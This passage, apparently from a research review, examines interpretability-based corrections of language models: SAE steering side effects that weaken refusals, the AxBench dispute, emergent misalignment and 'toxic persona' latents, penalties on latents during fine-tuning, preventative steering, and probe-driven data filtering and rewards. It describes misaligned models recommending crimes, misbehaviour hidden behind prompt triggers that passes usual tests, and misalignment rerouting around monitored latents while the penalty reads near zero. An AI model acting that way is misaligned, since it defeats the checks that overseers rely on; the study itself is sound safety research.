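Because the models' compliance rate was 0% before steering, any disturbance that affected refusals could only raise it, so the result doesn't show that steering favours compliance in particular. Steering still poses a risk that ordinary benchmarks can miss, since MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1% at the strength used for Llama. A small safety test could miss it too, because latents that broke one refusal often left others intact. If a latent caused compliance with 4.6% of requests, a test of ten randomly chosen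 requests would produce no compliant responses about 62% of the time.

### Suppressing the wrong outputs

A correction can also appear to work because of its side effects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. They warn that aggregate scores hide this difference.

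For example, suppose a model completes 100 sentences about people, giving 50 stereotyped completions, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 20 that are irrelevant. Stereotypes make up 62.5% of the relevant completions. If steering turns all 20 irrelevant completions into ones that contradict the stereotype, that share falls to 50%, which looks balanced, even though the model still gives 50 stereotyped completions.

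Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they vary mostly along a few directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the finding matters because developers usually correct models that have already been fine-tuned.

### Can side effects be predicted?

Testing every latent on every ability would take too much computation, so Duan asked whether simple statistics could identify the troublesome latents before any steering. He measured the effects of 300 latents in each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, using a small step of α = 1.

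One measure was stability, the average absolute cosine between a latent's effect on next-word scores in one context and its average effect over all contexts. The other was collateral change, the number of latents in a later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on next-word scores. The predictors included how close a latent's decoder direction is to its neighbours, how often the latent is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction affects words directly.

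On latents left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured numbers of disturbed latents was 0.38 to 0.63, depending on the model. Duan then used such predictions to select latents and tested them on new text:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral change, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
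| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Selecting latents that looked clean reduced collateral change by about a quarter in Llama, but even those latents had very different effects from one context to another. Crowded decoder directions best predicted collateral change in GPT-2, while direct effects on words were the best predictor in Pythia and Llama. A developer would therefore have to measure some latents in each new model before predicting the collateral change from the rest.

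These results don't yet show that the method would have prevented losses like those in Phi-3 Mini. The steps were small, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral change faded when Duan doubled the step. He also counted collateral changes with another SAE, which misses changes in the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct.

### The dispute over AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AxBench* that SAEs are not a good tool for steering. For each layer they tested in Gemma 2, they took 500 descriptions of latents from Neuronpedia, a public collection, and steered the model to bring each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. SAEs scored far below prompting and fine-tuning, and also below a much simpler method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

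In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied with a paper whose title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Their SAEs came close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA fine-tuning, though still below prompting. Both groups used Gemma 2 9B and the same three-part score, but other parts of their tests differed:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Automated descriptions of latents | Tags that users gave to Stack Exchange posts |
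| Selection | 500 sampled latents per layer | The 50 best matches between latents and tags |
| Answers used to choose each strength | 5 | 15 |
| SAE score | Far below LoRA | Close to LoRA for several forums |

Jørgensen and Hansen matched a latent to a tag if the latent was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the output. When they instead tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, so the two groups largely agree on how well a typical latent with an automated description steers.

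Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues' original test used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. A shared strength therefore can't explain the gap, although choosing each strength from only five answers would make the choice less reliable.

Better labels probably explain part of the improvement, since Wu and colleagues blamed some of the poor SAE scores on shallow descriptions. Easier concepts explain part of it too. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and LoRA might have too, but its score in the comparison comes from the old concepts. Like the filter Arad and colleagues used, keeping only the best matches leaves out any target without a good latent. The method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

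AxBench combines its three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" latent and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got full marks for the concept but zero overall. When they amplified an "alcohol" latent and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2.

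Their SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, so the remaining gap in the overall score probably comes from two side effects, lost fluency and ignored instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. The benchmark may understate the damage because it doesn't test whether a steered model still answers factual questions correctly or refuses harmful requests.

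### Which failures would an accurate reading prevent?

If wrong readings caused most of the trouble, directions that detect a concept better should also steer better. Wu and colleagues measured both, and their averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models show little connection:

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
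| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The three best detectors are almost equally accurate, but their steering scores differ more than fivefold. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Better labels can fix a wrong description of a latent. But a probe can detect a concept almost perfectly and still give a poor direction for steering. Training a direction for both detection and steering, as ReFT-r1 does, recovers part of the lost steering performance.

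Changing a feature would do some damage even if its direction were identified correctly. Steering along random directions weakened refusals, although those directions had no interpretation that could be wrong. Moving an activation far along a perfectly identified feature's direction would still shrink all the other features when the next layer rescales the activation.

The refusal experiment is harder to classify. Latent 22373 did increase refusals, so O'Brien and colleagues were right about its main effect. But their SAE had only 24,576 latents, and a latent in a small SAE can mix in other features through hedging. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the benchmark loss comes from the vector's length alone. If the random vector did much less harm, the latent could be mixed with other features, which a better SAE might fix, or the model could also use the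 refusal feature for ordinary questions, which no SAE could fix.

A more direct way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to steer only when a classifier flags the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this and ran a first test. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts at random, the average loss on MMLU with the clamp at 12 would fall from 33 points to less than 2. Users whose prompts were wrongly flagged would still get the badly degraded model, and any harmful request the classifier missed would not trigger steering.

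## Does misbehaviour return when only some features are blocked during training?

Steering has to stay in place for as long as the model runs, so its side effects persist too. A developer can instead intervene during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the unwanted behaviour, so that it needs no edit afterwards. The most detailed experiments with this approach involve emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

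### Emergent misalignment and persona latents

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and personal finance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as its first three. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

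To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by how much their average activity had risen in the misaligned versions. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most affected misbehaviour. Amplifying these latents made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing them made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest latent is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others respond to sarcasm.

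Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas, or consistent ways of answering, from its pretraining text, including unpleasant ones. Strengthening an unpleasant persona makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also affects answers on every other subject. The experiments show that the latents control the way the model answers, but they don't show that the model has a lasting goal.

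No single latent accounts for all the misbehaviour. Amplifying the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while amplifying one of the sarcasm latents produced factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar spread across latents in four other models, where fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened latents for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened latents for refusal and empathy.

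Just 35 further training steps on correct code, with four examples per step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, though it left the model more likely to write insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that later fine-tuning on good examples can leave misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. It found the same for diluting the bad data and for inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training. A model can therefore pass the usual tests and still misbehave in settings they don't cover.

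### Blocking the latents with a penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent the problem by penalising a small set of latents during fine-tuning. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents, which reads the output of layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, then used the pair of models to choose the latents:

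1. They ran both models on the same 44 prompts that OpenAI had used, and kept the 250 latents whose average activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most.
2. They steered with each candidate in both models. To pass, a latent had to induce misbehaviour in the original model when they pushed it the way fine-tuning had, and repair the misaligned model when they pushed it back. About 80 latents at most went on to the next step.
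3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and recorded its effect at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. For the main experiments they took the 20 latents that repaired the misaligned model best.

Unlike attribution, this procedure measures each latent's effect directly. It also produces a sign for each latent. Call the latents that rose with misalignment K⁺ and those that fell K⁻. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

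L = L_task + λ L_block

L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)² over K⁺ + Σ ReLU(zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² over K⁻ ]

Here zₖ is the latent's activity in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty is one-sided. If a K⁺ latent has an activity of 1.0 in the original model, a rise to 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a fall to 0.5 adds nothing.

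Training succeeded if the model still learned to give bad advice on the chosen subject but behaved well elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of test prompts. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but 12% of the answers at λ = 100,000 were incoherent.

The 20 latents from the finance experiment also worked on other subjects. The seven training sets covered bad advice on finance, health, careers, law, education and cars, and code with security holes. The published averages cover six of them. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14%. The last figure is relative, so a model that gave the trained bad advice 80% of the time would instead give it about 77% of the time.

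Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most helped only partly, so the steering tests were useful for choosing latents. Misalignment fell sharply when the set grew from 10 to 13 latents, but penalising only the three added latents had little effect. The misbehaviour seems to depend on many latents together, which makes it hard to know when a set is complete.

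### What happened in longer training

These results come from one epoch, a single pass through the 5,900 training examples. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, the model gave misaligned answers to about 32% of the test prompts. That isn't far below the 40% after one epoch with no penalty, although the learning rates differed. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout.

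A developer who watched only the 20 latents would have seen a successful correction. This can happen because a latent's activity depends on the activation *x* only through the weighted sum eₖ · x, where eₖ is the latent's row of the encoder. Suppose training shifts an activation from *x* to x + Δ. If eₖ · Δ = 0 for each of the 20 latents, none of their readings changes and the shift adds nothing to the penalty. An activation in this model has 4,096 entries, so these 20 conditions leave at least 4,076 dimensions in which Δ can vary freely. Most shifts in those dimensions probably have little to do with misbehaviour, but the penalty does nothing to prevent any that make later layers produce the same bad answers.

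A toy model shows why the return takes time. Let *p* be the strength of a persona that the penalty blocks, and *q* the strength of one it doesn't block. Both start at zero. Suppose the loss is (3 − 3p − q)² and the amount of misbehaviour is 3p + q. Without a penalty, gradient descent mostly raises *p*, because raising *p* lowers the loss faster than raising *q*. If a strong penalty holds *p* at zero, only *q* can grow, and the gap between 3p + q and 3 closes at a tenth of the speed. If unblocked training closed 99% of the gap in one epoch, blocked training would close 37% in one epoch, 60% in two and 90% in five. Misbehaviour eventually approaches 3 in both cases, so blocking *p* only delays it.

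The real model was under some pressure of this kind, since its loss on the bad advice stayed slightly higher with the penalty than without it.

### How strong is the evidence for rerouting?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for why the misbehaviour returned. The latents may have changed their meaning as the model changed, so that the penalty no longer acted on the right features. Training may have rerouted the misbehaviour through other directions at layer 20 or earlier. Or the layers after 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, may have learned to produce the misbehaviour from harmless activations.

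They tested the last explanation by freezing layers 21 to 32. In one-epoch training, this cut misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Misalignment still returned in longer training, so it doesn't require changes in those layers.

Activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with those from another, supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the model in which misalignment had returned and, for each token it generated, replaced the activation at layer 20 with the one the original model computes for the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to zero, none of the answers was incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers kept their new weights but didn't produce the misbehaviour when they received the original model's activations. In a weaker test that patched only the prompt's tokens, replacing activations in earlier layers reduced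 misalignment more than replacing them in later ones.

However, patching replaces the whole activation, so it can't show which part carried the misbehaviour. The result fits both rerouting through other directions and a change in what the 20 latents represent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but this is fairly weak evidence against a change in the latents, because good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent kept its role.

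Another possibility, which they don't list, is that the 20 latents have low activations on the training answers but become more active on the test prompts. The penalty averages over tokens in the training answers, which are all about finance, so it could miss this change. Measuring their activations on the test prompts would show whether it happens.

The best evidence that other directions are involved comes from a second search for latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned, and found a new set of 20 latents at layer 20. On a score that adds induced and repaired misbehaviour, the new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. When they penalised a combined set of 100 latents from both searches, misalignment was lower at every epoch and penalty strength they tried.

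Some of that improvement may come from the size of the set, since larger sets generally worked better. Penalising 100 latents from the first search alone would show how much the new ones contributed. However, a strong penalty on many latents can destabilise training. The penalty worked much better at layer 20 than at the last layer.

Longer training may itself be harmful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early avoids misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. This could explain why the pressure towards misbehaviour lasts into later epochs, but not how misbehaviour returns while the penalty stays near zero. It also doesn't fully explain the Llama model's behaviour, since that model was already 40% misaligned after one epoch without blocking.

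Together, the tests provide good evidence that the returning misbehaviour depends on activations at layer 20, and reasonable evidence that latents outside the original set contribute to it. They don't show how much of it passes through other latents and how much through dark matter, which penalties on latents can't target.

### Supplying the trait during training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that removes the training data's reward for a trait instead of opposing it with a penalty. The researchers obtained a vector for a trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination by subtracting a model's average activation when it doesn't show the trait from its average when it does. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that produces these traits and compared two corrections. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the change in behaviour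 but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The method that removes the reward, called preventative steering, adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. It also limited the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU.

Suppose the training answers are most likely when the activation lies 5 units further along *v*, the persona vector for an unwanted trait. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to produce the whole shift. If the developer adds 3 units during training, the weights need to produce only the other 2, and only those 2 remain when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer adds all 5, the weights don't need to produce any of the shift.

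By the same account, harmless data requires no shift, so if the developer adds 3 units anyway, the weights should learn to subtract 3, leaving the model with less of the trait than it started with. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi fine-tuned the Qwen model on correct medical answers and on answers it had written itself. Preventative steering reduced its sycophancy and hallucination scores from their usual levels to about zero, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

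They found a larger drawback when they taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made the model hallucinate more, perhaps because the model represents new and invented facts similarly. Preventative steering strong enough to return hallucination to its normal level reduced accuracy on the new facts to 79%, while subtracting the vector after training reduced it to 37%.

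An inaccurate vector causes a subtler problem. Suppose the training data requires a shift of 5 units along the trait's true direction. As with steering, a vector whose cosine with that direction is 0.8 also shifts the activation 3.75 units sideways when it is scaled to supply those 5 units. Training then adjusts the weights to cancel the sideways shift, and this adjustment remains after the developer removes the vector, leaving the model with an unwanted shift in the opposite direction.

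The side effects that Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured could partly have this cause. They trained three models on data that induces hallucination, with and without preventative steering, and tested them with harmful requests from a standard benchmark:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeed, without steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
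|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, its target. This side effect was mostly welcome, but with the sycophancy vector, the success rate of harmful requests on the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and different safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions. MMLU and coherence stayed almost constant, so the usual checks would not have revealed these changes.

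Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself, and much of the steering's effect may have been to undo that damage. Each figure also comes from a single run. Hallucination stayed high in these tests, whereas Chen and Arditi reduced it to its normal level on the facts task. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at only one, which may partly explain the difference.

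Steering a model away from a misaligned persona during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, did this while fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering along random directions didn't raise them. The arithmetic above would produce this result, because if steering subtracts 3 units during training, the weights have to learn a shift of 8 instead of 5. Drake and Eberstadt prefer another explanation, that the persona is only one part of how a model learns openly harmful advice.

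In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's one-epoch comparison, their penalty balanced safety and task performance better than preventative steering did. They don't report a similar comparison for longer training, where the two methods might differ most. Under the penalty, strengthening the trait still helps the model fit the training data, but preventative steering with a complete and accurate persona vector removes that benefit.

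### Projecting the concept out of the gradient

Another way to block a feature is to edit the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. If *g* is the gradient at some layer and *d* is the feature's direction, with length 1, the developer replaces *g* with

g − (g · d) d

The gradient then has no component along *d*, so it does not directly strengthen the feature at that layer. Its components at right angles to *d* are unchanged, so training can still strengthen another direction that would serve the same purpose.

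Goodfire's pirate example illustrates its broader claim that projection "will eventually fail" whenever the data requires the model to learn the concept. Goodfire gives no measurements to support this claim. The closest evidence is that misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, which used a penalty instead of a projection but likewise blocked only some features.

Other results look more favourable to projection. Drake and Eberstadt reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code by keeping the fine-tuning at right angles to the persona direction. They also cite Casademunt and colleagues, who removed chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning and cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model. The reduction remained when they tested the model without removing those directions.

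These results are compatible with Goodfire's claim, which is about what happens eventually. Drake and Eberstadt trained for only one epoch, which is also how long BLOCK-EM's penalty appeared to work. Goodfire's claim also applies only when the model needs the concept to fit the data. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so it may still have an easy way to fit the data when the persona is blocked. That is less likely when the blocked concept is what the training examples teach.

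### Pulling activations towards a reference

Instead of choosing latents, a developer could pull all of them towards normal values. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) did this to make Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to jailbreaks, using an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 19. Of the 100 latents that best predicted a jailbreak's success, an average of 10.2 were active at the last token of successful prompts, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones.

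The researchers averaged each latent's activity over the unsuccessful prompts to get a reference z̄. They then trained LoRA adapters in the layers before layer 19 to reduce the mean squared difference between *z* and z̄ on the successful prompts. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The paper reports that 90.39% of the jailbreaks that had worked on the original model no longer did. The ones that still worked would be only about 4.4% of all the prompts, so both figures can be right only if some prompts that used to fail now succeeded. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

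This loss covers every latent in the SAE and penalises changes in both directions, so it leaves fewer ways around it than a penalty on 20 latents. But it is computed only at the last token of the prompt, and it still does not penalise changes confined to the reconstruction error. The reference is also an average over many different requests, so matching it exactly would erase differences between prompts that the model needs. The small drop in MMLU performance suggests that training stopped well short of an exact match.

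The results don't show whether broader coverage prevents misbehaviour from returning, because Suresh and colleagues trained the adapters only on the alignment loss, with no second set of examples that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Their test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts. In contrast, BLOCK-EM applied its penalty while every training step rewarded bad advice. A comparable test would fine-tune the model on such advice for several epochs with the alignment loss still in place.

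## How complete is a correction when a probe selects the data or gives the reward?

BLOCK-EM held down certain latents while every training step still rewarded bad advice. A developer can avoid that conflict by removing the bad examples or changing the reward so it no longer favours bad advice. A probe can guide either change, and published results for both approaches are detailed enough to trace how the probe's errors affect the corrected model.

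### Finding the responsible training examples

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers also released its training data and intermediate versions. The developers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one, and DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The answers came from 20 language models. GPT-4o graded them, and the developers used the best answer as the accepted one and a random one of the others as the rejected one.

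DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in the test. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when the request ended with such an instruction, although it still refused most requests without one. Xiao and Aranguri found this without looking for it, by comparing changes in the model's answers with a random sample of the training pairs, clustering the similarities and reading what was in each cluster. Other clusters showed that the model had learned to use more bold type and to answer greetings at greater length.

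To trace the fault to particular pairs, they computed two kinds of vector, both from the model as it was before DPO. Let ā(p, r) be the average activation at layer 20 over the tokens of answer *r* to prompt *p*. Then

behaviour vector = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

pair vector = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

In the first line, r₀ is a harmless answer from before DPO and r₁ a harmful one from after it. In the second line, r⁺ and r⁻ are the accepted and rejected answers to a training prompt *q*. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts and scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between its vector and that average. A high score suggests that training on the pair pushes the model from refusing towards complying.

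The averaged vector serves as a probe, although it comes from a subtraction rather than a trained classifier. Adding it to the earlier model's activations raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with an extra instruction, but had little effect on requests without one. The vector can therefore cause the fault as well as detect it.

### Filtering and switching

Xiao and Aranguri changed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated DPO from the start. They either filtered the pairs, which means deleting them, or switched them, so that the accepted answer became the rejected one. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 120 separate test prompts, with randomly chosen pairs for comparison:

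| Pairs changed | Filtering, by probe | Filtering, random | Switching, by probe | Switching, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Filtering 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, reduced harmful answers by 63%, and switching them reduced harmful answers by 78%. But switching 30,000 random pairs also gave a 35% reduction, presumably because it weakens everything the model learns from DPO, including the fault. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Filtering 12,000 random pairs raised the rate of harmful answers above the original 7.63%, so differences of about half a percentage point may well be due to chance.

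A false alarm does more harm under switching than under filtering. Count a correctly labelled pair as +1 and a wrongly labelled one as −1. Deleting a correct pair takes it from +1 to 0, while switching it takes it to −1. By the same count, switching also doubles the benefit of a hit.

Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 selected pairs have wrong labels and the rest of the dataset is correct. Filtering removes every error, along with about 5% of the correct pairs. Switching repairs the 10,000 but creates 20,000 new errors, so the number of errors doubles. The harmful behaviour could still fall, because many of the new errors would concern other subjects. In general, switching reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the selected pairs are wrong.

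Xiao and Aranguri don't report how many of their 30,000 pairs had wrong labels. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. However, the scores followed a roughly normal distribution centred near zero, and the top 8% of a normal distribution begins only 1.4 standard deviations above its mean, so the selection probably included many pairs that had little to do with the fault. Even a high-scoring pair may not be clearly mislabelled. In one published example, a user asks for a medieval-sounding insult for "tobi". The accepted answer calls him "dumber than a turnip" and the rejected one refuses, so switching them teaches the model to refuse a request for a joke.

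The effects on other benchmarks fit this account:

| | Original DPO | Filtering 30,000 by probe | Switching 30,000 by probe | Switching 30,000 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5% | 72.9% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| XSTest (harmless requests refused) | 6.8% | 9.2% | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Filtering left mathematics and instruction-following almost unchanged. Switching lowered the mathematics score by about four points whether the pairs were chosen by the probe or at random, so the loss seems to come from reversing a large number of labels, many of them correct. The rise in refusals of harmless requests is less certain because each refusal figure has a standard error of almost two points.

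Switching the 3,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest helped less than deleting them, even though the probe should be most accurate on those pairs, which should make switching more helpful. At 12,000 pairs, switching those chosen by the probe did worse even than switching pairs at random. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs some minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise, but they did not test this.

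Filtering only 3,000 pairs using a language model's toxicity ratings reduced harmful answers to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% using the probe. The probe did better than the language model at 30,000 pairs, and ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30 instead of $500.

After filtering, the rate of harmful answers was still 2.86%, compared with close to zero before DPO. A coarser correction worked better. Xiao and Aranguri identified which of the 20 source models had supplied unusually many of the top 3,000 pairs, and deleted every pair containing an answer from the worst four. This reduced the rate to 2.33%, or to 1.17% when they scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 separate behaviour vectors. Neither version noticeably lowered the mathematics score.

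This worked even though accepted answers from those four models alone make up about a quarter of the dataset. A probe that misjudges many individual pairs can still identify a bad source, because random errors largely cancel when averaged over thousands of pairs. There is no comparison with deleting four random sources, so some of the improvement may come from removing so much data.

The remaining rates also depend on GPT-5-mini, which judged the answers. It agreed with a human on 90.6% of 500 answers, half of which it had marked as harmful. If even 2% of the answers it marked as clean were harmful, the true rate after switching would be about 3.6% instead of 1.7%. The experiment covers one fault in one family of models, largely because few developers release the data needed to repeat it.

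### Turning probes into a reward

In data selection, a developer uses the probe once, before training. A probe that gives the reward scores new answers at every step, and the model adapts to those scores. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported factual claims, in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained on about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Their system uses four probes:

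1. A localisation probe marks where each checkable claim, such as a name, date or citation, begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. The model then sees the flagged claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage doing so, often starting "actually, let me check that".
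4. A correction probe or a retraction probe, depending on the choice, scores the passage. That score provides the main part of the reward.

Unlike the linear probes described earlier, these probes are small attention networks that can combine information from many tokens. Their labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, which extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers and checked each one twice with web search. Claims on which the two checks disagreed went into a separate class for insufficient information. Gemini found about 23% of the claims unsupported. It also graded the passages used to train the two reward probes.

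Prasad and colleagues gave unreadable or overly vague passages zero reward or a small penalty, whatever the probe's score. They capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65, because admitting uncertainty is easier than supplying the right fact. They estimate that getting every reward from Gemini over 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes a passage, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations:

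reward = g(f₀(passage))

Here f₀ is the frozen model and *g* is the probe. Since f₀ never changes, a given passage gets the same score throughout training, and the model can get a higher reward only by writing something different. A penalty on the trained model's own activations doesn't have this property. Freezing the copy doesn't correct the probe's mistakes, so the kinds of passages it overrates continue to be rewarded too much, as wrong answers were under the faulty verifiers.

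### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. In use, it generates 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim, takes the most common choice of action and keeps the highest-scoring candidate for that action. It then inserts the passage into the answer, and the model continues writing from there. Averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from:

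| | Hallucinations per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without inserted passages | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with inserted passages, before counting what they resolve | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting resolved claims and adding new errors | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points belong to the trained model by itself. A developer who removed the probes after training would lose the rest.

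The largest part, 35 points, comes from what the model writes after an interruption. Once an answer contains a few corrections, the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of it. The model also makes fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this drop accounts for little more than one of the eight hallucinations that disappear.

This effect depends little on the quality of the corrections. The untrained model resolved only about 21% of the hallucinations that the probes detected, yet inserting its passages lowered the number of hallucinations per answer from 17.5 to 13.0. With the same probes monitoring it, the untrained model achieved a total reduction of 31%. Training and choosing among 32 candidates therefore added about 27 percentage points of the 58% total reduction.

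### From the probe's errors to the answer

On the validation data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56, so it missed 44% of the hallucinations. Unlike in validation, the probe was now reading the trained model's activations and relying on the localisation probe to mark the claims. These figures alone do not show that the probe had deteriorated.

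The strict threshold alone can explain the low recall. The probe wrongly flagged an average of about 0.9 of the roughly 50 other claims per answer, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 and that false-alarm rate would catch about 54% of its targets. When no passages were inserted, recall was also nearly the same before training (62%) and after (61%).

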